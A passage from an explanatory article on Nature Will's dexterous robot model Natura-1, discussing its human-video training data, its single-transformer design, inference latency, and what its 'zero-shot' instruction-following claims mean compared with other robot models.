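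How Nature Will cleaned the video is also unclear. The company built its own data pipeline and sensor gloves, but the coverage doesn't explain what the gloves were for. EgoScale used gloves in two ways. Its human demonstrators wore them with wrist trackers during the short matching stage, to record exact finger positions instead of estimating them from film. Its teleoperators used the same equipment to steer the robot. Nature Will could have used its gloves for either purpose or both. If people wore them for a substantial share of the million hours, Natura-1's data would be considerably better than DYNA-2's.

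The number of hours is also a poor measure of variety, which was the reason for using human video. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who is optimistic about first-person data, pointed out to Yi that repeating one clip 100,000 times adds hardly any information. Mifeng's million hours cover a little over 500 kinds of task, or up to 2,000 hours for each. EgoScale's collection covers 6,015 tasks, with an average of three and a half hours for each. The two teams probably count tasks differently, but that can't explain all of such a large gap. If Nature Will's footage is mostly factory workers repeating the same few movements, a million hours may be much less useful than it sounds. A count of tasks and places would be more informative than the total hours.

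### What the camera misses

The most common objection to human video is that it doesn't capture touch or force. Yi gives the example of a sewing worker who feels through the cloth whether two edges line up and adjusts her grip accordingly. The camera records her fingers moving but not how hard they press.

The robot hand in EgoScale takes target angles for its joints. To squeeze a jar, the policy has to aim the fingers slightly past the surface of the glass, so that they keep pushing against it without reaching the target. On film, a fingertip stops at the surface whether the person is gripping hard or barely touching, so the angles retargeted from video produce little or no squeeze.

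Robots trained on human video do manage tasks that depend on contact, such as turning a key in a lock. EgoScale's policy used camera images and the robot's own joint state, apparently without touch sensors, and pretraining improved its handling of bottle caps, syringes and cards. Much of the difficulty is presumably in getting the fingers to the right place at the right moment. A model can learn that from video, and robot demonstrations then teach it how hard to push. This argument is convincing for DYNA-2 and EgoScale because they had robot data for each task. It is less convincing for Natura-1 on a task it has never practised, where it has to estimate the force from whatever its one round of post-training taught it about other objects.

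The hand poses are another worry, because software that estimates 21 keypoints from ordinary video makes many mistakes, especially when the object hides the fingers. If the mistakes are random, they mostly average out over a large amount of data. EgoScale's results support this. In most tasks, pretraining on a large, noisy set of human video beat training on the small, accurate matching set alone.

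Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the software always guesses the same wrong posture for a thumb hidden behind a jar, more film will only teach the model that posture more firmly. The scaling law for prediction error might not reveal this, because the "correct" answers in the test film presumably came from similar software. Only the robot's performance can reveal it, which is one reason to pay more attention to the rise from 0.30 to 0.71 than to the neat scaling curve. Some accurate recordings, such as EgoDex or footage from people in sensor gloves, should also help correct such errors.

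The last main objection is that human and robot hands differ too much, but the evidence for transfer between them is better than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues took their model, which had learned to move a five-fingered hand with 22 joints, and adapted it to a Unitree robot with three fingers and seven joints. Human pretraining raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks. DYNA-2 learned to twist off a bottle cap with a pair of five-fingered hands after 10 to 13 minutes of robot data (the technical report and the press release give different figures). Both models still needed a small amount of data from the new hand.

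Nature Will's researchers seem more worried about this. One told LatePost that any change to the action is "devastating" and basically means the training was for nothing. The remark probably refers to the format in which the model represents movements, including decisions such as which joints to retarget to. If it also applies to hands, Natura-1's million hours are tied quite closely to the 20-joint hand that Nature Will chose, and switching to a better hand next year could mean repeating the most expensive part of the training. EgoScale's result with the three-fingered robot suggests that the problem is less severe. Nature Will could settle the question by running Natura-1 on another company's hand and publishing how much new data it needed.

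## One model for language, video and action

EgoScale's model and DYNA-2 both learned from human video, but EgoScale's is a **vision-language-action model** (VLA), while DYNA-2, which has separate stacks of layers for video and action, is a **world-action model** (WAM). NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a VLA as a pretrained model that reads images and text, and a WAM as a pretrained model of video or of how the world changes, each then trained to output movements. Nature Will says Natura-1 belongs to neither family and hopes its design will scale up better.

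### A language model with a motor module

GR00T N1, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, is a small and well-documented VLA. It has 2.2 billion parameters in two modules, a slow one for understanding the scene and a fast one for moving. Suppose someone tells a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands to pick up a red cup:

1. The slow module, a vision-language model, receives the camera image as 64 tokens (the units in which a network handles its input), along with the tokens of the instruction.
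2. About ten times a second, it turns them into lists of numbers that represent the scene and the request.
3. The fast module reads those lists and the present joint angles. It starts with 16 future movements filled with random numbers and corrects them in four passes.
4. A small decoder, specific to that robot, converts the result into targets for the arm and finger joints, which the robot carries out at 120 a second.

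A batch of future movements like this is an **action chunk**. Sixteen movements at 120 a second cover 133 milliseconds. The fast module needs about 64 milliseconds to produce them on a data-centre chip, so the next chunk can be ready before the current one runs out.

The method in the third step is flow matching, which many recent robot models use. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation*, write out the training rule. The computer takes a recorded movement a and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

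x = (1 − t) · ε + t · a, with t between 0 and 1

The network takes x as input and learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. If a finger joint should be at 30 degrees and the noise is −10, the right output is 40. Four passes that each add a quarter of this change the angle from −10 to 0, 10, 20 and finally 30 degrees.

There are usually several good ways to pick up a cup. A network trained to give a single answer tends to average them, which could put the fingers halfway between the handle and the rim. With flow matching, different noise can lead to different grasps, each of which is consistent.

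In GR00T N1, the slow module passes lists of numbers to the fast one, and NVIDIA trained the two together. People often call the slow module a planner, though here it doesn't write a plan for the fast one to follow.

### A video model that also moves the robot

Runway, an American company best known for generating video, introduced a WAM called Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026 and published a technical account in November. Anyone can download the weights and use them commercially. Praxis-1 predicts a robot's actions from camera images, the robot's state and a task.

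Runway's *Policy Model* shows how a programmer uses this kind of policy, with a code sample for an earlier system. The program first sends one image and the instruction to pick up the red cup and place it on a shelf. It then repeatedly sends a new camera frame and the current joint readings, receives an action chunk, and has the robot carry it out.

A video model predicts the next frames of a video. Given an image of a hand beside a cup, it can generate frames in which the fingers close and the cup rises. A WAM connects such predictions to movements in at least two ways. 1X, maker of the humanoid robot NEO, has its model generate a video of the task and then derives the robot's actions from it. Other systems learn video and actions together. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), a WAM for dexterous hands, one part of the network learns during training to predict future images from the actions.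 A mask hides those images from the part that chooses the actions, so that part uses only the current view. The robot can therefore presumably skip generating the video when it needs to act quickly.

Praxis-1 still needs fine-tuning before it can control a particular set of fingers. Runway says that video pretraining gives it a head start on a new robot, because it has already learned something about how objects behave and how tasks unfold. A WAM can learn from video even if nobody has labelled the hand movements, because every second provides something to predict. But much of what it learns to predict, such as the pattern on a tablecloth, doesn't help with handling a cup.

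### No master

Nature Will's head of architecture told LatePost that Natura-1 differs from both VLAs and WAMs because it has no "master" modality (kind of data, such as text, video or movement). On this view, the language model does the central reasoning in a VLA and the video model does it in a WAM, with everything else subordinate. LatePost also cites a joke by the NVIDIA scientist Jim Fan that VLAs should be called LVAs because language comes first.

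Natura-1 is a single transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Nature Will trained it jointly on language, images, video and action. Machine Heart contrasts this with systems that use separate modules to understand instructions, predict the world and generate actions. If someone asked Natura-1 for the red cup, the same network would read the request and output the finger movements. The words, images and movements would presumably all be tokens in one sequence and pass through the same layers.

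The company also calls Natura-1 closer to "end-to-end", since one model handles video, actions, the user's intention, memory and motor control. But in its tests, the higher of the two success rates came with memory and error correction added, so the basic version must have run without them. It is unclear whether Nature Will built these abilities into the network or added software around it.

Putting everything in one sequence doesn't by itself make the modalities equal. Joint training usually minimises a weighted sum of errors, something like

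L = λ₁ · L(language) + λ₂ · L(video) + λ₃ · L(action)

where the developer chooses the weights λ. Suppose the model sees ten frames a second, each with 64 tokens as in GR00T N1, and one action token per frame. A million hours would then contain about 2.3 trillion video tokens and only 36 billion action tokens. If every token counted equally, video would dominate the training 64 to 1, and Natura-1 would be a video model in all but name. Nature Will may well have corrected for this, but it is unclear how.

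### Does a master modality hold a model back?

Nature Will argues that a master modality reduces scaling to collecting more of one kind of data. This is partly right, because training a language-based model on movements can damage what it already knows. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) describes NEO-VLA, a VLA from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia. When the researchers fine-tuned it on robot actions alone, it lost its ability to understand and produce text. After training in tidy scenes, it succeeded in only 10.7% of simulated tasks in randomly altered ones. Mixing in data on understanding images and text raised this to 69.4%. The two kinds of data did conflict, but the researchers largely fixed the problem by changing the mixture, without abandoning the VLA design.

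The scaling results fit Nature Will's argument less well. EgoScale's VLA kept improving up to 20,000 hours of human video, and DYNA-2 up to a million. So the best public evidence that Natura-1's training data is useful comes from the two designs that supposedly limit growth. The argument is particularly weak against WAMs, because a video model can make use of more first-person film. A master modality might still become a bottleneck at a larger scale, but nobody seems to have shown this yet.

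A better argument for joint training is that it may produce more useful representations. NEO-VLA's backbone learned from raw pixels and words together, without a separate image encoder. With this backbone frozen and only the action module trained, NEO-VLA scored 90.9% on a set of simulated tasks. The same approach with Qwen3-VL, a ready-made vision-language model, scored 79.5%, and giving the action module access to Qwen's intermediate visual features lowered that to 64.9%. The two backbones differ in other ways too, so joint training may not explain the whole gap. The result also supports only part of Nature Will's case, because NEO-VLA still uses a separate action module.

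Xie and colleagues, at Tsinghua and ByteDance, make a reasonable case for modeling human and robot movement separately. They worry that training a single representation on robot data will overwrite what it learned from people. Their model has three parts. The first plots a path through space, the second predicts how a human hand would move along it, and the third converts this into commands for the robot. Later parts can read from earlier ones, but errors in the robot's movements don't change the part that models human hands.

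Their model predicted hand positions in first-person video with an average error of 13.6 centimetres, against 15.4 and 18.5 for two earlier systems, though the separation may not explain the lower error. The worry clearly applies to Natura-1, which learned from people first and robots second, but its short post-training may have limited the damage.

#### Fingers and words

The company's second argument is that language can't describe fine hand movements. This is surely true, since nobody could write down how to pinch a wonton skin in enough detail for a robot to copy it. But it is a weak objection to VLAs like GR00T N1, whose fast module receives lists of numbers from the slow module, not sentences. The fast module also reads the joint angles directly and learns from recorded movements.

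A milder version of the argument is more convincing. Training a model mostly to connect images with words does little to preserve details that words leave out, such as the exact position of the cup's rim. According to DoNews, separate image encoders tend to lose edges, depth and local shape. When the NEO-VLA team interfered with individual layers, the early ones (0 to 10) affected the predicted movements most. This suggests that control depends heavily on visual detail that a VLA could miss if it read only the backbone's final output. A developer can address this by training everything jointly, or by letting the action module read the earlier layers, as NEO-VLA does.

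Neither approach supplies a sense of touch, which Natura-1 also seems to lack.

#### The bitter lesson

LatePost connects the design to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems, as researchers keep doing, helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computation eventually work better. For example, chess programs that searched deeply beat programs full of human chess strategy. A division between "brain" and "cerebellum", the part of the brain that coordinates movement, looks like the sort of human idea Sutton warned about.

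The analogy is imperfect. The modules in GR00T N1 learn from data, so the human contribution is a rough division of labour, which is much less than a book of chess openings. Natura-1 also contains many human choices, including the format of its actions. The essay is about what wins in the long run, so a start-up can't use it to judge whether 50 billion parameters and a million hours are enough for the simpler design to win in 2026.

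The lesson could count against Natura-1. Koetsier reports a debate about whether large general AI models will make much of the specialised training for robots obsolete. He cites Ashish Kapoor of General Robotics, who describes robot intelligence as a three-layer cake. Models like Natura-1 are in the middle layer, which may be disrupted. If generality and computation matter most, a model that controls only hands might lose to one that also writes code and proves theorems.

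Robots also have to respond quickly. A chess program can usually take longer to compute a better move, but a robot holding a slippery cup can't wait, so a larger model is useful only if it still responds in time.

### A difference of degree

Other developers were arguably already on the "third path". WAMs such as *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* model video and action jointly. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 handles text, images, video, audio and actions in one framework, according to *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026). *DM0* proposed training from scratch, or nearly so, treating data on sensing and movement as a "first-class citizen" alongside language and vision. Machine Heart's *比英伟达早，大晓Kairos原生一体化世界模型定义物理AI新路线* (2026) describes Kairos, a "natively integrated" design for understanding, generation and prediction that the Chinese company 大晓机器人 announced in December 2025, before Nature Will existed.

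LatePost reports that Nature Will replied that builders of VLAs and WAMs also talk about end-to-end models but in practice usually separate planning from motor control. This is a fair description of many systems. Cosmos 3 has two transformer towers, one for text and one for everything else. *PRIME W0* (2026) has four training stages. The developers first train a vision-language model, then teach it movements as if they were words, then freeze it and attach a separate action decoder. They train all the parts together only in the last stage.

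The reply is weaker against WAMs in which video and action interact throughout the network. Those systems may have separate parameters for each kind of data, but they don't have a planner that sends commands to a motor module. Natura-1 seems to take this integration further.

Whether Natura-1 counts as a third kind of model also depends on how VLAs and WAMs are defined. *WALL-WM* (2026) uses "VLA" broadly for models that predict actions from images and language, which would include Natura-1. It uses "WAM" for models that explicitly couple actions with future observations, which would also include Natura-1 if it predicts video. NVIDIA's narrower definitions require a model to be built from an existing language or video model. Under those definitions, Natura-1 is outside both categories only if Nature Will didn't start from such a model, which is unclear. The team said it had nothing to refer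 to when designing Natura-1, but a new design can still start with an existing model's weights, and a nine-month-old company would have had good reason to use them.

### Fifty billion parameters in a tenth of a second

Natura-1 has about 23 times as many parameters as GR00T N1, and each control loop must finish within 100 milliseconds. Its mixture-of-experts design probably makes this practical.

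In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every parameter of each layer. A mixture of experts replaces the largest block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small network called a router. The router scores the experts for each token x and sends the token only to the k with the highest scores:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. InternLM's *Intern-S1-Pro*, a scientific model with a trillion parameters, has 512 experts and uses eight for each token, so about 22 billion parameters are active at a time. Developers often add a training penalty, as *PRIME W0* does in its action decoder, to stop the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts.

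Engineers don't assign subjects to these experts, but the router might learn during training to send movements to one group of experts and words to another. Natura-1 would then have learned something like a motor module, which Sutton would presumably prefer to one designed by engineers.

#### A worked example

At two bytes each, 50 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes. An ordinary model of that size uses all its parameters on every pass, so the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes from memory each time. If only 5 billion parameters were active, it would have to read 10 gigabytes. The 5 billion is an assumption, since it is unclear how many Natura-1 uses. The table gives the reading time on a data-centre chip and on a computer small enough to fit inside a robot, for one pass and for four, the number GR00T N1 uses to correct its movements.

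| Computer | Memory speed | 50 billion: one pass / four | 5 billion: one pass / four |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 (data centre) | 4,800 GB/s | 21 ms / 83 ms | 2 ms / 8 ms |
| NVIDIA Jetson Thor (robot) | 273 GB/s | 366 ms / 1,465 ms | 37 ms / 147 ms |

An ordinary model would need most of the 100 milliseconds just to read its parameters on the data-centre chip, and on the robot's computer it would miss the deadline on the first pass. The smaller active set makes the deadline easy to meet in the data centre and at least conceivable on the robot, especially if the developers store each parameter in less than two bytes.

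Two milliseconds is the best case, because different tokens can choose different experts. Suppose a chunk has 16 action tokens and each independently picks a tenth of the experts. The chance that none of them picks a particular expert is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so the chip has to read about 81% of the experts. One pass on the H200 then takes 17 milliseconds. Neighbouring movements are similar and probably share many experts, so the true figure would be between the two.

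The saving in arithmetic is more dependable. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. *PrismWAM* (2026), a WAM with about 6 billion parameters, uses three camera views and five recent frames in one of its tests. At 64 tokens per image, that would be 960 tokens. With 50 billion active parameters, processing them takes about 96 trillion operations, or nearly 100 milliseconds on an H200 running at its theoretical maximum speed. With 5 billion, it takes about 10 milliseconds. An ordinary model would therefore spend the whole loop processing the images, unless it could reuse work from earlier frames. But the mixture of experts doesn't save any storage, because the router may select any expert, so all 100 gigabytes must stay in memory.

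#### How fast is 100 milliseconds?

For a robot model, 100 milliseconds is ordinary. GR00T N1's slow module runs at the same rate, and the dexterous policy RLDX-1-PT takes 43.7 milliseconds per step on a high-end gaming graphics card. Natura-1 is unusual because it takes 100 milliseconds with 50 billion parameters.

Natura-1 could take longer than one loop to respond to a surprise. If the cup slips just after the camera takes an image, the slip won't appear until the next image, up to 100 milliseconds later, and the response may take another 100. A freely falling cup drops about 20 centimetres in those 200 milliseconds. People tighten a slipping grip in under a tenth of a second because they feel the slip in their fingertips.

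Action chunks let the hands move more smoothly than they could with ten commands a second. If Natura-1 output ten movements in each loop, the fingers could get a new target every 10 milliseconds. A longer chunk gives the model more time to compute and keeps the motion consistent, but the later movements are based on an old image. Developers often compromise by predicting a long chunk and using only the beginning. *PrismWAM* predicts 16 or 32 movements, depending on the test, and separately sets how many the robot executes before the next prediction.

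Developers also have to choose what the numbers in a chunk mean. *PrismWAM* uses the robot's 14 joint positions in one test and seven changes to a gripper's pose and opening in another. Joint positions are unambiguous but specific to one robot. Changes in pose transfer more easily between robots, but small errors can add up.

### What is known about the design

Nature Will has made the general idea of Natura-1 clear, but an outside engineer would need much more to rebuild the model or judge the design:

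| | Known | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Number of experts and active parameters |
| Training | Joint training on language, images, video and action | Loss functions and their weights; whether training began from an existing model |
| Actions | 20 joints per hand, controlled by the main model | How the model encodes movements; length of its action chunks |
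| Speed | 100-millisecond control loop | Which chips it needs; whether they are on the robot |
| Ablations | Ding says the team did all of them | What they found |

Most of these details belong in a technical paper, so their absence from the press coverage doesn't suggest that Nature Will is hiding them. The most important details are the ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes.

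They are especially important for this kind of model because so many parts change at once. Two separate projects, both called OpenWAM, started from this problem. The one hosted at Stanford notes that developers often vary the video backbone, the training targets and the way video and action interact together, which makes their choices hard to compare. The other, *OpenWAM* (2026), describes existing systems as so tightly coupled that it is hard to tell which choices matter.

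Natura-1 has the same problem, because it combines a new design with far more parameters and video than most of its rivals. To show that the design helps, Nature Will could train two models of the same size on the same data, one with a separate motor module and one without, and publish both scores. Repeating this at two or three sizes would be better, because the company's claim is about which design improves more with scale. If Ding's team did every ablation it could, it may already have some of these results.

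## What "zero-shot" means here

Besides dexterity, Nature Will's other priority for Natura-1 is what it calls "zero-shot instruction following". In machine learning, a "shot" is an example of the task. A few-shot model gets a handful of examples before it tries a new task, a one-shot model gets one, and a zero-shot model gets only the instruction.

Zero-shot ability would be worth a lot of money, because collecting examples is much of the cost of putting a robot to work. Koetsier expects that a model that really had it would make advanced manipulation far easier to get into. According to LatePost, several people in the industry, including Unitree founder Wang Xingxing, treat zero-shot ability as the sign that robotics has reached its "GPT moment". The same article warns that it is harder to confirm than a score, because someone watching a robot succeed can't see what it trained on.

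### The definition

LatePost uses "zero-shot generalisation" to mean that a model can act directly on a request in ordinary language, much as a badminton player can pick up pickleball almost at once. The developers must not have trained the model specifically for the test task, and the post-training data must not include the same combination of object, scene and instruction.

The condition about combinations is easy to meet. Suppose the robot data includes 50 objects, 10 scenes and 20 instructions, or 10,000 possible combinations. If the robot practised 1,000 of them, covering every object, scene and instruction at least once, the other 9,000 would still count as new. A robot that had practised picking up a red cup in one room would meet the condition by picking up the same cup in another room.

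The meaning of "zero-shot" therefore depends mostly on the condition about the test task, and how strict that condition is depends on what counts as one task. If "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the bowl on the shelf" are two tasks, it rules out little more than the condition about combinations does. If both belong to a single task of putting things on shelves, it rules out a model that has practised putting even one object on a shelf, and success would mean much more.

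Machine Heart describes Nature Will's aim in stricter terms, as following instructions in scenes and tasks the model has not seen. It is unclear which standard the company used to choose its tests.

### Six things that can be new

A cup is enough to illustrate most of the possibilities:

| What is new | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Fetch me the mug" instead of "pick up the cup" | That both requests mean the same thing |
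| Scene | The same cup on a cluttered shelf | Where the cup is and how to reach it |
| Object | A cup with an unfamiliar shape | Where the fingers should go |
| Combination | A cup and a coffee machine, familiar only from separate tasks | How to join two skills |
| Skill | Twisting a lid off, after only ever lifting cups | A movement |
| Robot | The same job with a different hand | How its commands will move the new fingers |

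The table runs roughly from easy to hard, though a strange enough object can be harder than a simple new movement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives some support for this order, since Xiaomi's model follows instructions in unfamiliar places without fine-tuning but needs a little for new tasks. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* similarly finds that the best VLAs cope well with new meanings but struggle with unfamiliar movements in new places. That paper introduces a WAM called DreamZero as the remedy, so its team had a reason to stress the weakness of VLAs, but Xiaomi's model is a VLA and has a similar gap.

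In the simplest case, a robot that has practised lifting mugs by the handle is given a new mug with a slightly thicker handle. Only the object is new. A policy trained on enough different mugs should manage this, so success would be weak evidence of a general model. Real tests are often harder to classify than this one.

Or the mug might be familiar but its purpose new. Machine Heart's *AdaRoboVLG* (2026), an article on a system for choosing grasps, points out that a robot should usually hold a cup by the handle to pour water, but leave the handle free when passing the cup to someone. A robot that has only practised pouring has to work out the better grasp from the purpose of the request. If it has already held other objects by the body, holding the cup that way is a new combination rather than a new skill.

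Li describes a more surprising case, in which researchers at Generalist taught a robot running their model GEN-1.5 to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana against the table and swept with it, applying the same movement to a new object. When they swapped the banana for a dustpan, the robot used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan, then lifted it and tipped them into the bowl. The dustpan is better evidence of generality than the banana because the robot had to drop the sweeping motion it had just learned and combine pushing, lifting and tipping, which were probably all familiar, in a new way.

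The hardest case is a known object that needs a movement the robot has never practised. For example, some medicine bottles have a cap that turns only while pressed down. A robot may have lifted such bottles and twisted ordinary caps without ever pressing and turning a cap at the same time. If Natura-1's video shows people opening these bottles, the model has to adapt the movement to the robot's hands and estimate the force, which the camera didn't record. Otherwise, it has to produce the movement without an example.

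All these cases could count as zero-shot, which makes a single success rate hard to interpret. A model that succeeds on 70% of new mugs and 10% of new movements would score 64% on a test with 90 mugs and 10 movements, but 16% on a test with 10 mugs and 90 movements.

### Is anything unseen after a million hours?

A million hours is about 170 years of waking life, so if Nature Will's footage were a fair sample of what people do, a job that the average person does once a year would appear about 170 times. Even a job that comes up once in 60 years would appear about three times, and the chance of its being absent would be only 6%:

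P(absent) = e^(−170/60) ≈ 0.06

The footage is surely not a representative sample, because people paid to record it will do some tasks far more often than others. But it very likely includes most tasks that a company would think to demonstrate at a table with ordinary objects.

For Natura-1, "zero-shot" most plausibly means that the model was trained on many videos of people doing the task but on no robot demonstrations of it. Doing without robot data for each new task would be a real advance on EgoScale and DYNA-2, even if every test task appeared in Natura-1's video. A café owner who wants a robot to load the dishwasher won't mind that the model was trained on video of people loading one.

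According to LatePost, Wang and others think zero-shot success measures how well a model understands the world. Overlap matters more for this claim, because a model trained on recordings of 10,000 people opening a jar may need little understanding to open another.

The easiest way for Nature Will to check for overlap is to publish a list of every object, scene and instruction in the post-training data. That data is limited, so the list should be manageable, and it would show whether the tests met LatePost's definition.

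The video is harder to check because there is so much of it. Cut into ten-second clips, a million hours makes 360 million clips. A program can convert the description of each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The closest match to a test task t is then

s(t) = maxᵢ cos(e(t), e(cᵢ))

where e is the embedding, cᵢ is the description of clip i, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Researchers could plot the success rate against s. A steep fall for tasks without a close match would suggest that the model relies on near-copies. Descriptions leave things out, though, and "opens a bottle" could hide the push-and-turn cap, so a thorough search would compare hand movements as well.

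A stronger test would be to remove every clip of one activity, such as opening jars, then retrain the model and see whether it can still open them. Retraining the full 50-billion-parameter model would be very expensive, but Nature Will tested its designs on small models first and could use one of those. An even cheaper test would be to invent a new kind of latch after the data collection had finished, print it in plastic and ask the robot to open it. The latch couldn't appear in the training video, so nobody would have to search for it there.

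### "Not the red one"

According to Machine Heart, Natura-1 should be able to follow instructions that involve spatial constraints, relations between several objects, and negation. "Put the cup that isn't red to the left of the bowl" involves all three.

A robot can appear to follow instructions without using them. If every training scene with a cup and a shelf ended with the cup on the shelf, a policy could learn to put it there regardless of the instruction. A good test therefore changes only the instruction. If the robot does the same thing both times, it is responding to the scene rather than the instruction.

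Negation is hard to learn from descriptions of human video, which mostly record what people did and rarely what they avoided. The word "red" will usually accompany someone handling a red object, so a model that only matches words to objects will reach for the red cup even when told to pick up the cup that isn't red. Natura-1 also trained on language, where "not" is common, and that may help. But a developer could also teach negation directly, by having a program relabel "picks up the blue cup" as "picks up the cup that isn't red" wherever a red cup is also in view, so success with negation wouldn't by itself show that the ability came from general knowledge of language.

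The number of objects also matters. A robot that picks at random between two cups obeys "not the red one" half the time. With four cups it obeys 75% of the time, so adding objects makes this instruction easier to satisfy by chance, while "the red one" becomes harder.

New instructions are also easy to produce. Five objects and four relations (left of, right of, behind and in front of) give 80 different requests on one table, and each could count as a new combination. A large number of unseen instructions is therefore not very impressive unless the movements vary too.

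Finally, a robot can fail because it misunderstood the request or because its fingers slipped:

P(success) = P(right target) × P(successful movement, given the right target)

A model that chooses the right movement 95% of the time and completes 60% of those movements succeeds 57% of the time. A model with the two rates swapped has the same overall success rate, but its main weakness is understanding language rather than carrying out movements. It would therefore help to have the two rates separately, but Natura-1's are unclear.

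### Twenty-nine minutes without a cut

Nature Will's 29-minute film of untrained tasks should be more convincing than the six shorter films, because it is much harder to fill a film that long with only lucky attempts.

Suppose Natura-1 succeeds at half of all new tasks, and each attempt takes about a minute and a half, including the time to lay out the next objects. The film would contain roughly 20 attempts, and the chance that all 20 succeed is about one in a million. If the company shot ten such films, which would take about five hours, and released the best, that film would show 13 or 14 successes on average instead of ten, raising the apparent success rate from 50% to about 67%. A few failures in the long film would make it more credible.

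The company could still have chosen the tasks. If it privately tried 200 and filmed the 20 that worked best, the film could be quite misleading even with no cuts or retakes. An uncut film also can't establish that the tasks were new, since that depends on the training data. Unless the robot moved to other rooms, the film mainly tests new objects, instructions and movements rather than new settings. Letting visitors choose the tasks would deal with most of these problems.

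### When a task goes wrong

Machine Heart uses "emergent abilities" for the last group of Nature Will's tests, which check whether the model can work out how to continue by itself when a task isn't going well.

A robot can recover from some failures without any special ability. If a cup falls over, the next image shows a cup on its side, and the model can do whatever people usually do with one, without recognising that anything failed. Changing the method is harder. For example, a robot that can't get its fingertips under a flat card might slide it to the edge of the table and pick it up there. Undoing an earlier step, such as removing a crooked phone frame before carrying on, is harder still because the robot has to work out which step caused the problem.

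Human video is a plausible source for all of these, because people often fumble and correct themselves. Li attributes some of GEN-1.5's untaught behaviour to the repetitions, mistakes and recoveries that occur naturally in recordings of human work. Teleoperated demonstrations often contain fewer mistakes, so a policy trained on them may not learn how to recover from a slip.

Developers can also teach recovery directly. *EgoSteer* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The robot attempts the task with its current policy, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and the developers add the correction to the training data and retrain. After a few rounds, the data contains many of the situations that the robot's mistakes lead to.

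To show that Natura-1's recoveries are emergent, Nature Will would need to rule out corrections of this kind in its robot data. The benefit also looks modest so far. Adding memory, error correction and similar abilities raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points, equivalent to about one in eight of the tasks that the basic version failed. This may understate how often Natura-1 recovers, since the basic version could already correct some slips. A better test would be to disturb the robot on purpose, for example by knocking the cup out of its hand 50 times, and count how often it finishes the task.

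### What other developers mean by it

Other recent models also claim to handle new situations, but most of them test different kinds of novelty:

| System | What is new | What the model gets first |
|---|---|---|
| Natura-1 | Tasks and scenes, with 20-joint hands | One round of robot training, meant to serve all tasks |
| EgoSteer, 45 tasks | Mainly wording and the choice between possible tasks, with dexterous hands | Robot training and human corrections |
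| EgoSteer, five long jobs | The task | A few demonstrations |
| Dream-1 | Robot, task and place, with grippers | No data from that robot |
| GEN-1.5 | The task | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds |

EgoSteer is the closest to Natura-1, because it also learned from first-person video and controls dexterous hands. It used 9,606 hours of video, about 1% as much as Natura-1. Zhong and colleagues emphasise that it is "steerable", meaning that it does what the user asks even when the scene allows several tasks. It follows free-form instructions across 45 tasks, which is good evidence of instruction following but weaker evidence of zero-shot skill, because the robot training may have covered many of the same movements.

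On the five long jobs, which include folding a box, EgoSteer averaged 79% progress. Progress includes partly finished work, so the average would be the same if every attempt stopped 79% of the way through and the robot never folded a box. EgoSteer's big advantage is that its code, data and trained models are public, so anyone can search the video for a test task or try a new one.

Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) makes the boldest claim about novelty, that Dream-1 can control unfamiliar robots on unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places with no data from the robot in question. The company grew out of the DreamZero project, whose model needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot before it could attempt new tasks on it. The October release includes clips from 12 outside testing sites, with tasks such as pulling out a tissue, stacking cups and folding a box. Dream-1 also worked on the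 PR2, a research robot that came out 18 years ago.

The claim is limited to robots that have two arms with parallel grippers. These robots differ in size and reach, but a policy can control nearly all of them with the same 14 numbers. Moving to an unfamiliar hand with 20 joints would be a much bigger change. The evidence is also selective. Dream Labs describes its clips of 27 simulated robots, up to five for each robot, as "picked rollouts", so they can show that success is possible but not how often it happens. The clips from outside testers run at eight times normal speed, so 20 seconds of film shows nearly three minutes of work. The company describes the result as "early signs" of generalisation to new robots, which is about right. Anyone with a suitable robot can rent Dream-1 from $3 an hour and measure how often it fails.

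GEN-1.5 is one-shot by design. A person performs a short task once with a pair of simple grippers, and the robot then attempts it with the objects in new positions, with the model's parameters unchanged. Generalist also offers a slower option, which adjusts the model in one to ten training steps on a few minutes of data. Li reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, described a "holy grail" that the field had pursued for years and called GEN-1.5 the best result yet in that direction.

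A few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot to grasp from scratch. Generalist likens it to reminding the model of something it almost knows, and an instruction in words does much the same for Natura-1. In both cases the skill has to come from earlier training, and the person only specifies which skill to use. Zero-shot instruction is more convenient, but a demonstration can convey details that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of a brush.

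A comparison with Physical Intelligence's π0.7 would matter most. Machine Heart cites π0.7 as important progress towards general robot models, but says that achieving the same on dexterous hands is harder. Nature Will didn't test it because outsiders couldn't run it, according to LatePost. A fair test would give both models the same unfamiliar tasks and report results for new objects, new instructions and new movements separately. It would also include some tasks that a gripper can do. If every task needed fingers, π0.7 could lose for that reason alone, even if it generalised better.

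## The success rates and the models it was compared with

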